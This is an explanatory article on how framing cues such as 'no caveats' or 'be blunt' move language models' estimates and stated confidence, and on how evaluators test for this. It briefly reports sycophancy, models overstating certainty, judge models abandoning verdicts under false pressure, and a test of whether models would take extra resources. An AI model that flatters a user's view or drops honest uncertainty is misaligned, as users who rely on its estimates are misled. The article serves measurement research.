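# How framing cues in a prompt, such as a request to drop caveats, change a language model's answers

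## What framing cues are and how they could change an answer

A framing cue is a feature of a prompt's style, tone or wording that adds no evidence about the question. Common examples are "no caveats", "be blunt" and "reassure me". People add them to questions for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually because they want a shorter or plainer reply. The cue may change only the wording of the answer, or it may also change the probability, estimate, score or confidence in it.

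Suppose a homeowner asks a model how many weeks it takes to renovate a small kitchen (the answers here are invented). With nothing added (a neutral prompt), the model answers "about eight weeks, though late cabinets often hold things up". With "feel free to add caveats", it still says eight weeks but lists more things that could go wrong. With "no caveats, just a number", it answers "six". Each time, the homeowner then asks how sure the model is that the true figure lies within two weeks of its answer, and it says 60%, 50% and 85%, respectively.

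The last answer has no hedges, as the homeowner wanted. But the model's stated confidence, meaning the number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is, is 25 points higher than with the neutral prompt. Its estimate is also two weeks shorter, although the cue contained nothing about kitchens, builders or cabinets. Estimates and stated confidence are easy to confuse when the question is about a probability. If a model says "I'm fairly sure there's a 30% chance of rain", the 30% is its estimate and "fairly sure" is its stated confidence.

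### How a model arrives at an answer

A prompt is the text a model receives. It often includes a system prompt as well as the user's message. The system prompt is a set of instructions that a company or developer places before the conversation, and the user usually does not see it. A cue can appear in either part.

The model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes how probable each possible next token is, and the software normally picks one with some randomness. Because of this random selection, called sampling, the same prompt can yield eight weeks on one run and seven on the next. The noise floor is how much answers vary when someone repeats or merely paraphrases a prompt, and a cue has a demonstrable effect only if it changes answers by more than that. Each token also becomes input for the tokens after it, so a caveat about cabinets can influence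 a number that comes later in the answer.

Models learn to predict text in pretraining. Post-training then teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which is why they obey a request like "no caveats". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, reports that Ulmer and colleagues found in 2025 that models tend to put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty. Post-training is a plausible cause of this, and of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view a user seems to hold.

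A hedge is a word or sentence that expresses doubt or qualifies an answer, such as "perhaps" or "it depends". A caveat is a hedge that names a limit or an exception, such as the late cabinets. An earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, listed expressing uncertainty, as hedges do, among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025).

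Researchers define hedging differently. *Jagged Judges* (2026) also counts opposing arguments as hedging. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes "almost certain" among its sample hedges, though many readers would take that phrase as a sign of confidence. An AI judge, a language model that grades or scores text, often does the counting. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), AI judges score how confident a sentence sounds from 0 to 100, and are told to consider only the wording and ignore what they know about the subject. A change in wording could therefore halve the score without changing the estimate in the sentence.

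A model's stated confidence can be tested for calibration. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be right. Checking this requires many questions with known answers.

### Origins in psychology and in benchmark testing

Framing was first studied in people. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody; 72% chose the certain outcome. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the one under which 400 people would certainly die. Research on language models came to study wording through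 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points in one model, LLaMA-2-13B. The median gap across ten random formats was 7.5 points. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases on 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that rewording changed the ranking of models as well as their scores, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of the variation to rigid scoring, which the next section discusses as a matter of dispute. *Brittlebench* (2026) still measured losses of several points from typos and odd spacing, even in large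 models.

The benchmark studies measured whether answers stayed right, not whether estimates drifted up or down. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) explicitly distinguishes general prompt sensitivity, which is instability, from a framing effect, which pushes answers in a particular direction. A model is unreliable if its kitchen estimate changes at random with every rewording, but it has a different fault if the estimate falls whenever the user asks for a bare number, and averaging over many runs would not correct that fault.

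### Kinds of cue

A careful answerer has no obvious reason to change an estimate because of requests about caveats or length, tone, equivalent wordings or irrelevant numbers. A named audience or purpose, and some leading wording, can change what the user is asking.

**Caveats and length.** These cues specify the form of an answer, such as one sentence, no hedges, or just a number. The difference between two prompts can be very small. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, both prompts limit the answer to one sentence, and one adds a line telling the model to hedge if it is uncertain. A request to drop caveats may justify some rounding in an estimate of how long a kitchen will take, but it gives no reason to make the estimate shorter.

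**Tone and politeness** cues include "please", rudeness and "be blunt". In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found fewer markers of politeness in the later ones. If tone changed a model's estimates, people could get different figures simply because they had become less polite. "Reassure me" is a more awkward case because it asks for comfort. A model can fairly respond by choosing which true things to mention first, but not by giving a shorter estimate for the job.

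**Audience and purpose.** Someone who wants the figure "so I know how long to rent a flat" has told the model which figure would be useful. A renter needs one that holds even if the cabinets come late, so a higher number is not necessarily an error. "Explain it to a ten-year-old" gives the model much less information about which figure would be useful and should mostly affect the vocabulary.

**Leading or loaded wording.** A question such as "surely it can't take more than a month?" suggests its own answer. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) sorts rewordings of factual claims into source cues (an authority supports the claim), social cues (people widely accept it) and emotional cues, and requires that they add no new factual content. Emotional cues seem to meet that requirement. Source cues are more doubtful, because an authority's support, if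 real, is some evidence for the claim, and a model that gives it a little weight isn't making a mistake.

**Equivalent wordings** are two descriptions that are logically the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) pairs a 60% chance of a favourable outcome with a 40% chance of not achieving it. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) pairs "A is better than B" with "B is worse than A".

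An irrelevant number in the prompt can act as an anchor, pulling an estimate towards itself. For example, if the homeowner mentions living at number 40, the estimate might rise. But whether a number is irrelevant depends on the words around it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) presented the same default number in four wordings, in games where players take from or pay into a common pool. One wording described the number as pre-selected and open to change, and another began "The system suggests". A pre-selected number may be arbitrary, but a suggestion is advice, and a player could justify giving it some weight even without knowing its source.

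### Three explanations of a shifted number

Suppose that, over many repeats, adding "no caveats, just a number" to the prompt lowers the kitchen estimate from eight weeks to six. This could happen in at least three ways, which require different tests.

The cue may change how the model reports its estimate without changing the estimate itself. Perhaps the estimate is six to ten weeks under every prompt, and the model picks a point in that range when the prompt demands one number. If so, that number should fall inside the range the model gives under the neutral prompt, and the shift should disappear when both prompts require the same format, such as a median in whole weeks. Judgements that depend on the estimate should also stay the same, so a homeowner who asks whether seven weeks in a rented flat will be enough should get the same advice with or without the cue. This assumes that a model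 has something like an estimate apart from the words it produces, which only studies of model internals can examine directly.

The cue may instead lead the model to form a different estimate. If a reply mentions late cabinets and old wiring before giving the number, the model has those delays in its context when it produces the number, which it would not in a one-word reply. Tone could have a similar effect if blunt writing in the training data tended to come with more extreme figures. If the estimate itself has changed, the difference should remain when the answer format is fixed, and it should also affect the advice about the flat. On questions with known answers, it should also change accuracy or calibration, possibly for the better. For example, a cue that lowers the answer will help if the neutral answer was too high.

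The cue may also change how the model interprets the question. "How long does it take?" can refer to the builders' working time or to the wait until the owner can cook again, and "just a number" might make the model more likely to choose the narrower reading. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, base a general account of prompting partly on the idea that a prompt can make the same input appear as a different kind of task. Their prompts tell the model fairly openly what to attend to, such as contradictions between two sentences, so they influence the model more strongly than a style request does.

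Still, models have to infer what short prompts leave out. In the sample that Šekrst and Karlić studied, the share of prompts that left the requested action implicit rose by 14.9 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. Developers also want models to make these inferences. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* set the aim that models understand human intentions as well as the specific instructions they receive. A model built that way will treat a cue as evidence of what the user wants to know.

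If a cue works by changing how the model reads the question, the answer should shift most when the question is vague and less when the user spells everything out ("weeks from demolition until the stove works"). Users can seldom tell from the answer alone which reading the model chose. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of errors and overconfidence, models attempted 471 answers to questions with missing context, and only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the gap first. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, distinguishes "prompt sensitivity", when behaviour changes between equivalent tasks, from "specification fragility", when a model breaks down because the task was vague or incomplete.

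More than one of these explanations can be true of the same answer, and many results fit several of them. For example, if an answer still shifts when the format is fixed, that is evidence against a change only in how the model reports its answer, but the model could have either formed a new estimate or answered a different question.

### When a shift is a bias

In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman set out the principle of description invariance, which holds that the same problem should get the same evaluation however someone describes it. This principle is the basis for calling a shift in a model's answer an error. A model violates it by forming a different estimate from the same evidence, and if its estimates keep shifting in the same direction, the model has a bias.

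When a cue changes only how a model reports its estimate, the size of the gap between the estimate and the report matters. Rounding seven and a half weeks to eight is harmless. Turning an 80% chance into "yes, definitely" because the user dislikes maybes is a biased report even if the estimate didn't change, since the user sees only the report. A model that answers a different question isn't misreporting its estimate in this way, but it may have misread the question or failed to mention which reading it chose.

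In research on people, Sher and McKenzie (2006) pointed out in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that two logically equivalent descriptions can still carry different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. Their later reference entry, *Framing Effects*, gives the example of a research team. Speakers are more likely to mention a team's success rate when the team is generally impressive, and its failure rate when it is not, so a listener who rates the "success" team higher is drawing a sensible inference. They leave open whether the same holds for choices between gambles, such as the 600-lives problem. Fisher, a philosopher of rational choice, argues that people may not recognise that two descriptions are equivalent, in which case many apparent framing effects need not be irrational.

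Part of this also applies to language models, which are trained on human writing and could learn the same regularities. A user who writes "a 40% chance of failure" may be signalling a worry. In an experiment where a template produces both wordings, the choice of wording carries no such information, but the model has no way to detect that. The defence is much weaker for a request to drop caveats. Such a request gives the model some information about the user's patience but almost none about how long builders take, so a consistent drop from eight weeks to six would be hard to justify this way.

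## How evaluators test whether a cue moves an answer

If a model answers "eight weeks" to a neutral prompt and "six weeks" when "no caveats" is added, that single pair of replies shows very little about the cue, because the model's answers also vary from run to run. A proper test uses many questions, several wordings and repeated runs.

### Writing the prompts

The evaluator starts by choosing questions on which a cue could noticeably change the model's answer. If a model already gives an outcome a 99% probability, a cue can hardly raise it. Each question should define its outcome exactly, so that the cue is less likely to change how the model interprets the question.

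Next, the evaluator writes a neutral and a cued version of each question, identical except for the cue. If one prompt allows three paragraphs and the other demands "no caveats, just a number", the second removes the hedges, but it also shortens the answer and leaves the model no room to reason in writing before it gives a figure. If the estimate shifts, the evaluator can't tell which change caused it. In a better pair, both prompts ask for a short explanation and a percentage on the last line, and only one adds "no maybes, no qualifiers". *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) counts wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the task, the answer format and the level of reasoning the same.

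Many models can reason at length before they reply, and operators can switch this reasoning on or off. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) gave a small model extra training on medical advice, some of it harmful, and then asked it test questions about its behaviour. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan studied the effects of training rather than cues, but a cue's effect could also depend on the reasoning setting, so evaluators should at least hold it fixed and report it.

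A cue also makes the prompt longer, and a model might react to any extra text. To check for this, *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) included control prompts of matching length when it measured how much reasoning models wrote on programming tasks. The control prompts left the amount at 0.96 to 1.05 times the baseline, while requests to think deeply, to consider several approaches or to be as certain as possible increased it on all three models.

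The same experiment used four phrasings of each of these requests. Every phrasing of the request for several approaches increased the amount of reasoning, but a concise one tripled it and a verbose one multiplied it by 6.7. Likewise, a test with only one phrasing of "no caveats" would measure the effect of that phrasing, which could differ a lot from the effect of the request in general. Evaluators therefore paraphrase both the question and the cue.

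Paraphrases of a cue have to mean the same thing. "Skip the disclaimers" asks for a plainer answer, but a model could reasonably read "be decisive" as a request for a more extreme one. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had a model reword benchmark questions and kept only the versions that AI judges accepted as equivalent. People who checked 1,072 pairs agreed with this screening on 97% to 98% of them.

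### Running the prompts and extracting the numbers

The evaluator runs every prompt several times, each time in a fresh session, because a figure from earlier in a conversation could influence the next answer. The evaluator should alternate neutral and cued runs, since companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Repeats are still needed when the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) is set to zero. When Faghih and colleagues had models pick the most probable token at every step, repeated runs of the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

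Evaluators then extract the number from each reply using a fixed rule, written before they see the results. The rule has to cover ranges, units and replies that contain several figures. Suppose the model answers the neutral prompt with "usually 6 to 10 weeks, so plan for 8" and the cued prompt with "8". A rule that takes the first number will record a shift from 6 to 8, even though both replies recommend 8. Such errors are especially likely when the cue asks the model to drop caveats, because the neutral replies contain more numbers besides the final estimate.

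Evaluators need a separate count of refusals and replies without a usable number. A model might decline to answer the five hardest questions under the neutral prompt but answer them when the prompt forbids caveats. The two averages would then cover different questions and could differ even if no estimate had changed. The simplest remedy is to report how many answers are missing in each condition and repeat the comparison using only the questions the model answered in both.

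In *Clash of Languages*, a study of political neutrality in 16 languages, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) confirmed 790 refusals by hand among about 74,000 passages. Their main finding held when they redid the analysis without the refusing model's affected results, and again when they excluded the same language and topic for all 11 models. Missing answers can also have several causes. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared six prompt wordings on maths problems. Models sometimes copied the answer placeholder from the prompt and sometimes ran out of their 50-token allowance before they reached an answer. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished these failures from wrong calculations.

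Finally, the evaluator compares the shift with the noise floor. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be about zero, and its scatter shows how much apparent change is only noise. Kaplan also created changes of known strength to test whether the method could detect them, and calculated how large a change could have gone undetected when the method found none. An evaluator of cues could similarly add real evidence to a prompt, such as a builder's quote, and check that the estimate changes.

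### Separating the cue from the noise

A simple model of each answer has four parts:

answer = question + cue + wording + run-to-run noise

A model's measured answer can be divided into four parts: the question, the cue, the wording and the variation between runs. The question part is the model's typical answer to that question, and the cue part is the shift the evaluator wants to measure. The wording part is whatever a particular phrasing adds or subtracts, and the last part is the difference between runs of the same prompt. Repeating a prompt averages out the variation between runs but not the effect of wording, because every repeat uses the same phrasing. To average out the effect of wording, evaluators have to test more phrasings.

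Faghih and colleagues compared these two kinds of noise. They asked four models questions from three benchmarks, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and repeating each wording five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, correctness differed in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

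According to Messing, error bars that ignore wording and the choice of AI judge are too small, and adding more questions makes them more misleading because the bars shrink while the error from using one wording and one judge remains. In Messing's data on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety data, wording by itself explained less than 0.5% of the variance, and the AI judges explained far more. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, everything related to wording explained 2.7%. Wording noise is evidently large on some tasks and tiny on others, so evaluators have to measure it on their own questions.

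### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator asks a model how likely a kitchen renovation is to finish more than a month late, and runs each prompt 40 times. The mean answer is 20% with the neutral prompt and 27% with the prompt that says "no caveats". Answers to the same prompt vary from run to run with a standard deviation (SD), or typical distance from the mean, of 6 percentage points. The long-run average answer also varies between paraphrases of a prompt, with an SD of 2.5 points.

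The standard error of the difference shows how far the measured 7 points would typically stray from the true effect if the evaluator repeated the whole test:

standard error = √(2 × (w²/W + r²/(W × R)))

Here w is the standard deviation between wordings, r is the standard deviation between runs, W is the number of wordings per condition, and R is the number of runs of each wording. The factor of 2 is there because both conditions have noise.

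| Design | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% interval for the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, 40 runs, counting only run noise | 1.3 | 4.4 to 9.6 |
| One wording, 40 runs, with wording noise included | 3.8 | −0.4 to 14.4 |
| Ten wordings, 4 runs of each | 1.7 | 3.6 to 10.4 |
| Ten wordings, 40 runs of each | 1.2 | 4.7 to 9.3 |

If the evaluator counts only run noise, the shift is more than five times its standard error and looks certain, but with wording noise included, the same data are compatible with no effect. More runs would barely help, because even an unlimited number would leave the standard error at about 3.5. Spreading the original 40 runs over ten wordings would cut the standard error by more than half. An evaluator who has tried only one wording per condition won't notice the problem, because wording noise can't be estimated from those data.

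The evaluator can improve the test further by pairing the wordings, which means adding the cue to each of the ten neutral prompts rather than writing ten cued prompts separately. If a phrasing tends to produce high answers both with and without the cue, subtracting one result from the other cancels its influence. Suppose the averages of paired wordings have a correlation of 0.8 (also invented). Pairing then reduces the standard error from 1.2 to about 0.7 with 40 runs of each wording, but only from 1.7 to 1.4 with four. With so few runs, most of the error comes from variation between runs, which pairing cannot cancel. If the cue affects each phrasing differently, the correlation will be lower and the gain smaller.

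The evaluator calculates the ten differences and divides their standard deviation by the square root of ten. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for comparing two models on the same questions.

The example so far covers one question about one kitchen, but a general claim about "no caveats" requires many questions, each contributing one shift. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, with six paraphrases of each question, and treated the question as the independent unit because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to resemble each other. Treating every reply as independent can badly understate the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library, reports that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

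More questions and more repeats both cost money, and the best balance depends on the task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that noise from a model's varying answers was typically larger than noise from the choice of questions. When that is true, averaging over repeats makes the results much more precise. Evaluators should also look at the individual shifts, because a cue that raises half the estimates and lowers the other half can have a large effect on users even if the average shift is zero.

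### Expressing the size of a shift

Percentage points are a poor measure of shifts in probability near 0% or 100%. A rise from 1% to 8% makes an event eight times as likely, while a rise from 50% to 57% matters much less, yet both are seven points. Log-odds reflect this difference. An event's odds are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of its odds. The rise from 1% to 8% is a log-odds shift of 2.15, while the rise from 50% to 57% is a shift of only 0.28. In the worked example, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.37, a log-odds shift of about 0.39.

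Evaluators usually convert each answer to log-odds and then average. Averaging first gives a slightly different result. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so evaluators need a rule for them, such as treating 0% as 0.5%. The choice of rule can affect the result if one condition produces many such answers, as a request to drop caveats might well do.

For quantities such as weeks or dollars, the equivalent is the log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the cued answer to the neutral one. A drop from eight weeks to six has a log ratio of −0.29, and so does a drop from 80 to 60. This keeps the questions with the largest numbers from dominating the average. A doubling and a halving also average to zero, whereas the same changes in percentages (+100% and −50%) average to +25%.

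### Scoring hedges with an AI judge

An evaluator also needs to know whether the cue changed the wording, if only to confirm that the model obeyed it. Usually an AI judge scores each reply using a rubric, a written set of grading instructions. Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation of political even-handedness included a hedging rubric, which *Jagged Judges* reused both as a yes-or-no verdict and as a scale from 1 (most direct) to 5 (most hedged). Other rubrics measure how confident or assertive a sentence sounds.

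A framing cue can trigger errors in the rubric used to score answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses a rubric that scores short, decisive answers without hedges near the maximum of 100, so a bare "27%" would count as almost fully confident. An experiment that used this rubric to compare a neutral prompt with one asking for "just a number" would find a rise in confidence almost by definition.

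Replies that avoid the question also complicate these tests. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores decisiveness from 0 to 1 and gives the maximum to any answer that dodges the question, so a cue that led a model to stop dodging and offer a cautious estimate would lower its score. Some behavioural tests also define a good answer partly by whether it hedges. When Kaplan asked models whether they would take extra resources, he counted only declining as aligned, not a hedged reply. That suits Kaplan's purpose, but "no caveats" could change such a score simply by turning a hedged refusal into a flat one.

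Judges also differ from one another. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed even though one of them was neutral in tone but failed to engage with the request. In a test of framing and sycophancy, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the choice of grader affected the final score much more than the topic did.

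There is also no known set of rules for writing a good judging prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) coded 50 judging prompts for six features, including length, the verb used and the role given to the judge, and none of these features reliably raised agreement between judge models.

Repeating a judgement shows how noisy the judge is, but not whether its verdict is right. In *Jagged Judges*, nine models changed their hedging verdicts only 0% to 0.7% of the time when they saw the same item again or with trivial changes. But they reversed 54% of their yes-or-no hedging verdicts when a user falsely claimed, repeatedly over ten turns, that three reviewers disagreed.

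Evaluators usually defend an AI judge by reporting that it agrees well with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to show that significance tests on raw judge scores still produce too many false positives, and that on many measures the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". With enough replies, even a small bias against one condition will produce a significant difference. Arawjo recommends having people grade a small sample, using it to estimate the judge's error, and correcting the full result. In a test of caveats, that sample should include replies from both conditions, since the judge may misread bare answers and hedged answers differently.

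### Sensitivity indices and shares of variance

Researchers have also tried to express a model's overall sensitivity to wording in a single number, and two such indices date from 2024. For one of them, *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) collect a model's response to each prompt in a set with the same intent. For any two prompts A and B, they calculate how probable the response to B is after B and how probable it would have been after A. They then take the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities and divide it by the number of tokens in the response. The result measures how much the rewording mattered. POSIX is the average of this measure over all pairs in a set, and then over all sets.

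This index detects a change in the model's confidence even when the answer's text stays the same, but it requires access to token probabilities, which many companies no longer provide. In tests of eight small models of the time, changes to the prompt's template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrases had the largest effect on open-ended tasks.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler measure in *ProSA*. They scored each response from 0 to 1, averaged the absolute difference in score over all pairs of prompts for the same question, and then averaged over questions. If answers are scored as either right or wrong, a result of 0.1 means that two wordings of a question produce one right answer and one wrong answer 10% of the time. They also found that models were less sensitive to wording when they were more confident in their answers. That gives some reason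 to expect cues to matter most on uncertain estimates, where caveats are also most useful.

Neither index records the direction of a change, so they can help establish a noise floor but cannot show whether "no caveats" raises or lowers estimates.

Variance decomposition retains more detail by estimating how much of the total variation in answers comes from each source, such as the model, the prompt and the individual run. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, present it as useful context for interpreting benchmark results. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Prompts explained 36%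 of the variance in the ideas' originality but only 4% of the variance in their number. Variation between runs explained 34% of the variance in number, which a researcher who ran each prompt only once could easily have mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

The share of variance attributed to prompts depends heavily on which prompts the researchers choose. Haase and colleagues included creative personas alongside typos and light rephrasing, so their 36% doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase alone. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of the variance in neutrality was among passages written by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. This share stayed the same at temperature zero, so they attribute the variance to the prompts rather than to sampling. But their prompts also varied the genre and the aspect of the topic, and an article about one side of climate policy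 may reasonably lean differently from an article about another. The 88% figure is therefore probably much too high to use as a baseline for the effect of rewording alone.

### The ARENA project

In July 2026, a group of participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, tested how 14 models responded to reworded prompts. Their five-day project used three alignment evaluations, which measured honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy. A model generated 26 variations of the prompts, ranging from typos and formatting to changes in tone and sentiment, some at several strengths. AI judges scored the replies. The group expected larger models to be more stable and deeper changes to have larger effects.

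Neither expectation held up. Effects were mostly inconsistent, and a variation that raised a score on one model or evaluation often lowered it or left it unchanged on another. The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, though that trend came largely from a few weak Llama models. The group also compared the size of the changes, ignoring direction, with how much scores differed between repeats of the unchanged prompt. For almost all models, the variations changed sycophancy scores by more than repetition did. This pattern was weaker for honesty and persuasion.

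The design limits what these results can show. The group used only two base questions each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy, so that it could run each prompt more than once. It ran the original prompts 20 times but each variation only four times. The judges scored honesty and persuasion as yes or no, so one reply could change a variation's score on a question by 25 points. Many models also scored close to the minimum or maximum, so their scores could not move much further in that direction. Testing 26 variations on 14 models in three evaluations makes 1,092 comparisons, and about 55 of them would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no variation had any effect.

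The inconsistent results are therefore weak evidence that tone and wording have little effect, and better evidence that such a test needs many questions and repeats. The project's clearest finding, about hypothetical framing, is also weak evidence of how requests to drop caveats affect answers, because the project measured behaviour rather than estimates and a hypothetical framing arguably changes what the user is asking.

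### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in older benchmark studies came from the scoring. Some scoring methods required an exact string or format, and others compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options instead of using its written reply. A model could lose marks because a new template led it to write a correct answer in an unexpected form.

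One study ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the results with both rigid methods and an AI judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of maths problems, where the conventional grader could already recognise equivalent expressions, results were stable under both methods. This suggests that the instability came from rigid grading and not from the lack of an AI judge.

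Their own data also show that stable averages can hide changes in individual answers. People graded a sample of the answers by hand, and all 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 52% of questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 73% across all six benchmarks. On the remaining questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, but gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. The GPQA answers came from Gemma-2, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be steadier. Still, Faghih and colleagues used flexible grading, with AI judges for open questions and symbolic checks for maths, and found that changing the wording affected correctness more than repeating the same prompt did. Better scoring seems to remove much of the measured sensitivity, but not all of it.

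The argument applies only partly to free numerical estimates. An evaluator can still create a false shift by extracting the wrong figure, such as recording "two months" as 2 weeks or taking a number from a caveat. But once the figures are extracted correctly, the evaluator has no answer key to misapply. An AI judge can recognise that "three" and "3" are the same answer, but 20% and 27% are different estimates in any format. Right-or-wrong scoring can hide such shifts, since an estimate may move a long way and still be wrong.

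Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, studied how wording affects models' estimates. They asked five models questions such as how long it takes to travel from Boston to Paris, or to complete a San Francisco delivery route with a given number of stops. They paraphrased each prompt by translating it through two other languages and back into English. They then divided the variation in the answers into shares due to changes in what the user wanted to know (such as the number of stops), changes in wording, and the model's own variability. In larger models, changes in what the user wanted to know explained a greater share than in smaller ones, but wording also explained slightly more. Because the shares add up to one, testing a wider range of stops makes the effect of wording look smaller. The translations could also have altered the meaning of some prompts.

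Hua and colleagues varied instructions and answer formats, not requests for bluntness or certainty, so their result doesn't show that models ignore such cues. If anything, it suggests that the cues' effects are easier to measure. When neutral paraphrases produce nearly the same answers, a test needs fewer wordings to detect even a small shift from "no caveats".

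## Experiments that ask models to drop or add caveats

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's first paper, is the most direct test of a request to drop caveats. The student wrote 100 questions, half with checkable answers ("Who wrote Hamlet?") and half on matters of opinion ("Is remote work better than office work?"). Three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered three versions of every question. The neutral version added nothing to the question, another told the model to "feel free to share any caveats or nuances", and the third added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me."

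This produced 900 answers. GPT-4o-mini then acted as AI judge and scored each one from 0 (direct, with no sign of uncertainty) to 4 (avoids commitment). The mean scores were:

| Ending | Opinion questions | Checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats invited | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Nothing added (neutral) | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| "No maybes, no qualifiers" | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The paper's headline result is a drop of 1.95 points on opinion questions between the first and last rows. But an invitation to add caveats is itself a cue and accounts for 0.79 of those points. Someone deciding whether to type "no qualifiers" would otherwise send the plain question, so it is fairer to compare against the neutral prompt. The drop is then 1.16 points, still large at about one and a half standard deviations. On checkable questions, the neutral answers contained almost no hedges, so the demand for no qualifiers had little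 to remove.

The choice of baseline also affects how the three models compare. The paper describes Claude as the most cautious by default, but its "baseline" of 1.05 for Claude is an average over all three endings. With the neutral prompt, Claude scored 0.89 and the other two each scored 0.80. Claude stood out only when the prompt invited caveats, scoring 1.99 against 1.53 for Gemini and 1.26 for GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt demanded a straight answer, all three scored between 0.13 and 0.26.

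The student ran each prompt only once per model. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large average drop over 150 answers per condition, but each condition had only one wording. The third ending is curt and urgent and also opposes hedging, so the experiment can't show which of these features mattered. The student calls the difference between the endings "imperativeness" and writes that the endings avoid explicit instructions against hedging. But "no maybes, no qualifiers" is such an instruction, so the result mainly shows that the models followed it.

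The scoring was fairly rough. A human rater who scored 100 of the answers matched the judge's score exactly on 67 and came within one point on 92. GPT-4o-mini also graded its own answers. Larger and newer models might react differently.

### Did the answers themselves change?

The hedging score measures style, so it can't show whether an answer was correct or whether the model would have given a different one without the cue. The published examples offer some hints. In one, a model was asked for the best programming language for beginners. When invited to add caveats, it said that the choice often depends on the person's goals, that Python is widely recommended and that JavaScript is also good. When given a neutral prompt, it said that Python is often considered the best, followed by other options. When told to give a straight answer, it said that Python is the best.

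All three answers favour Python, but the last one leaves out the alternatives and states a common opinion as fact. On a question like this, removing the hedge changes the answer's meaning even if the recommendation stays the same.

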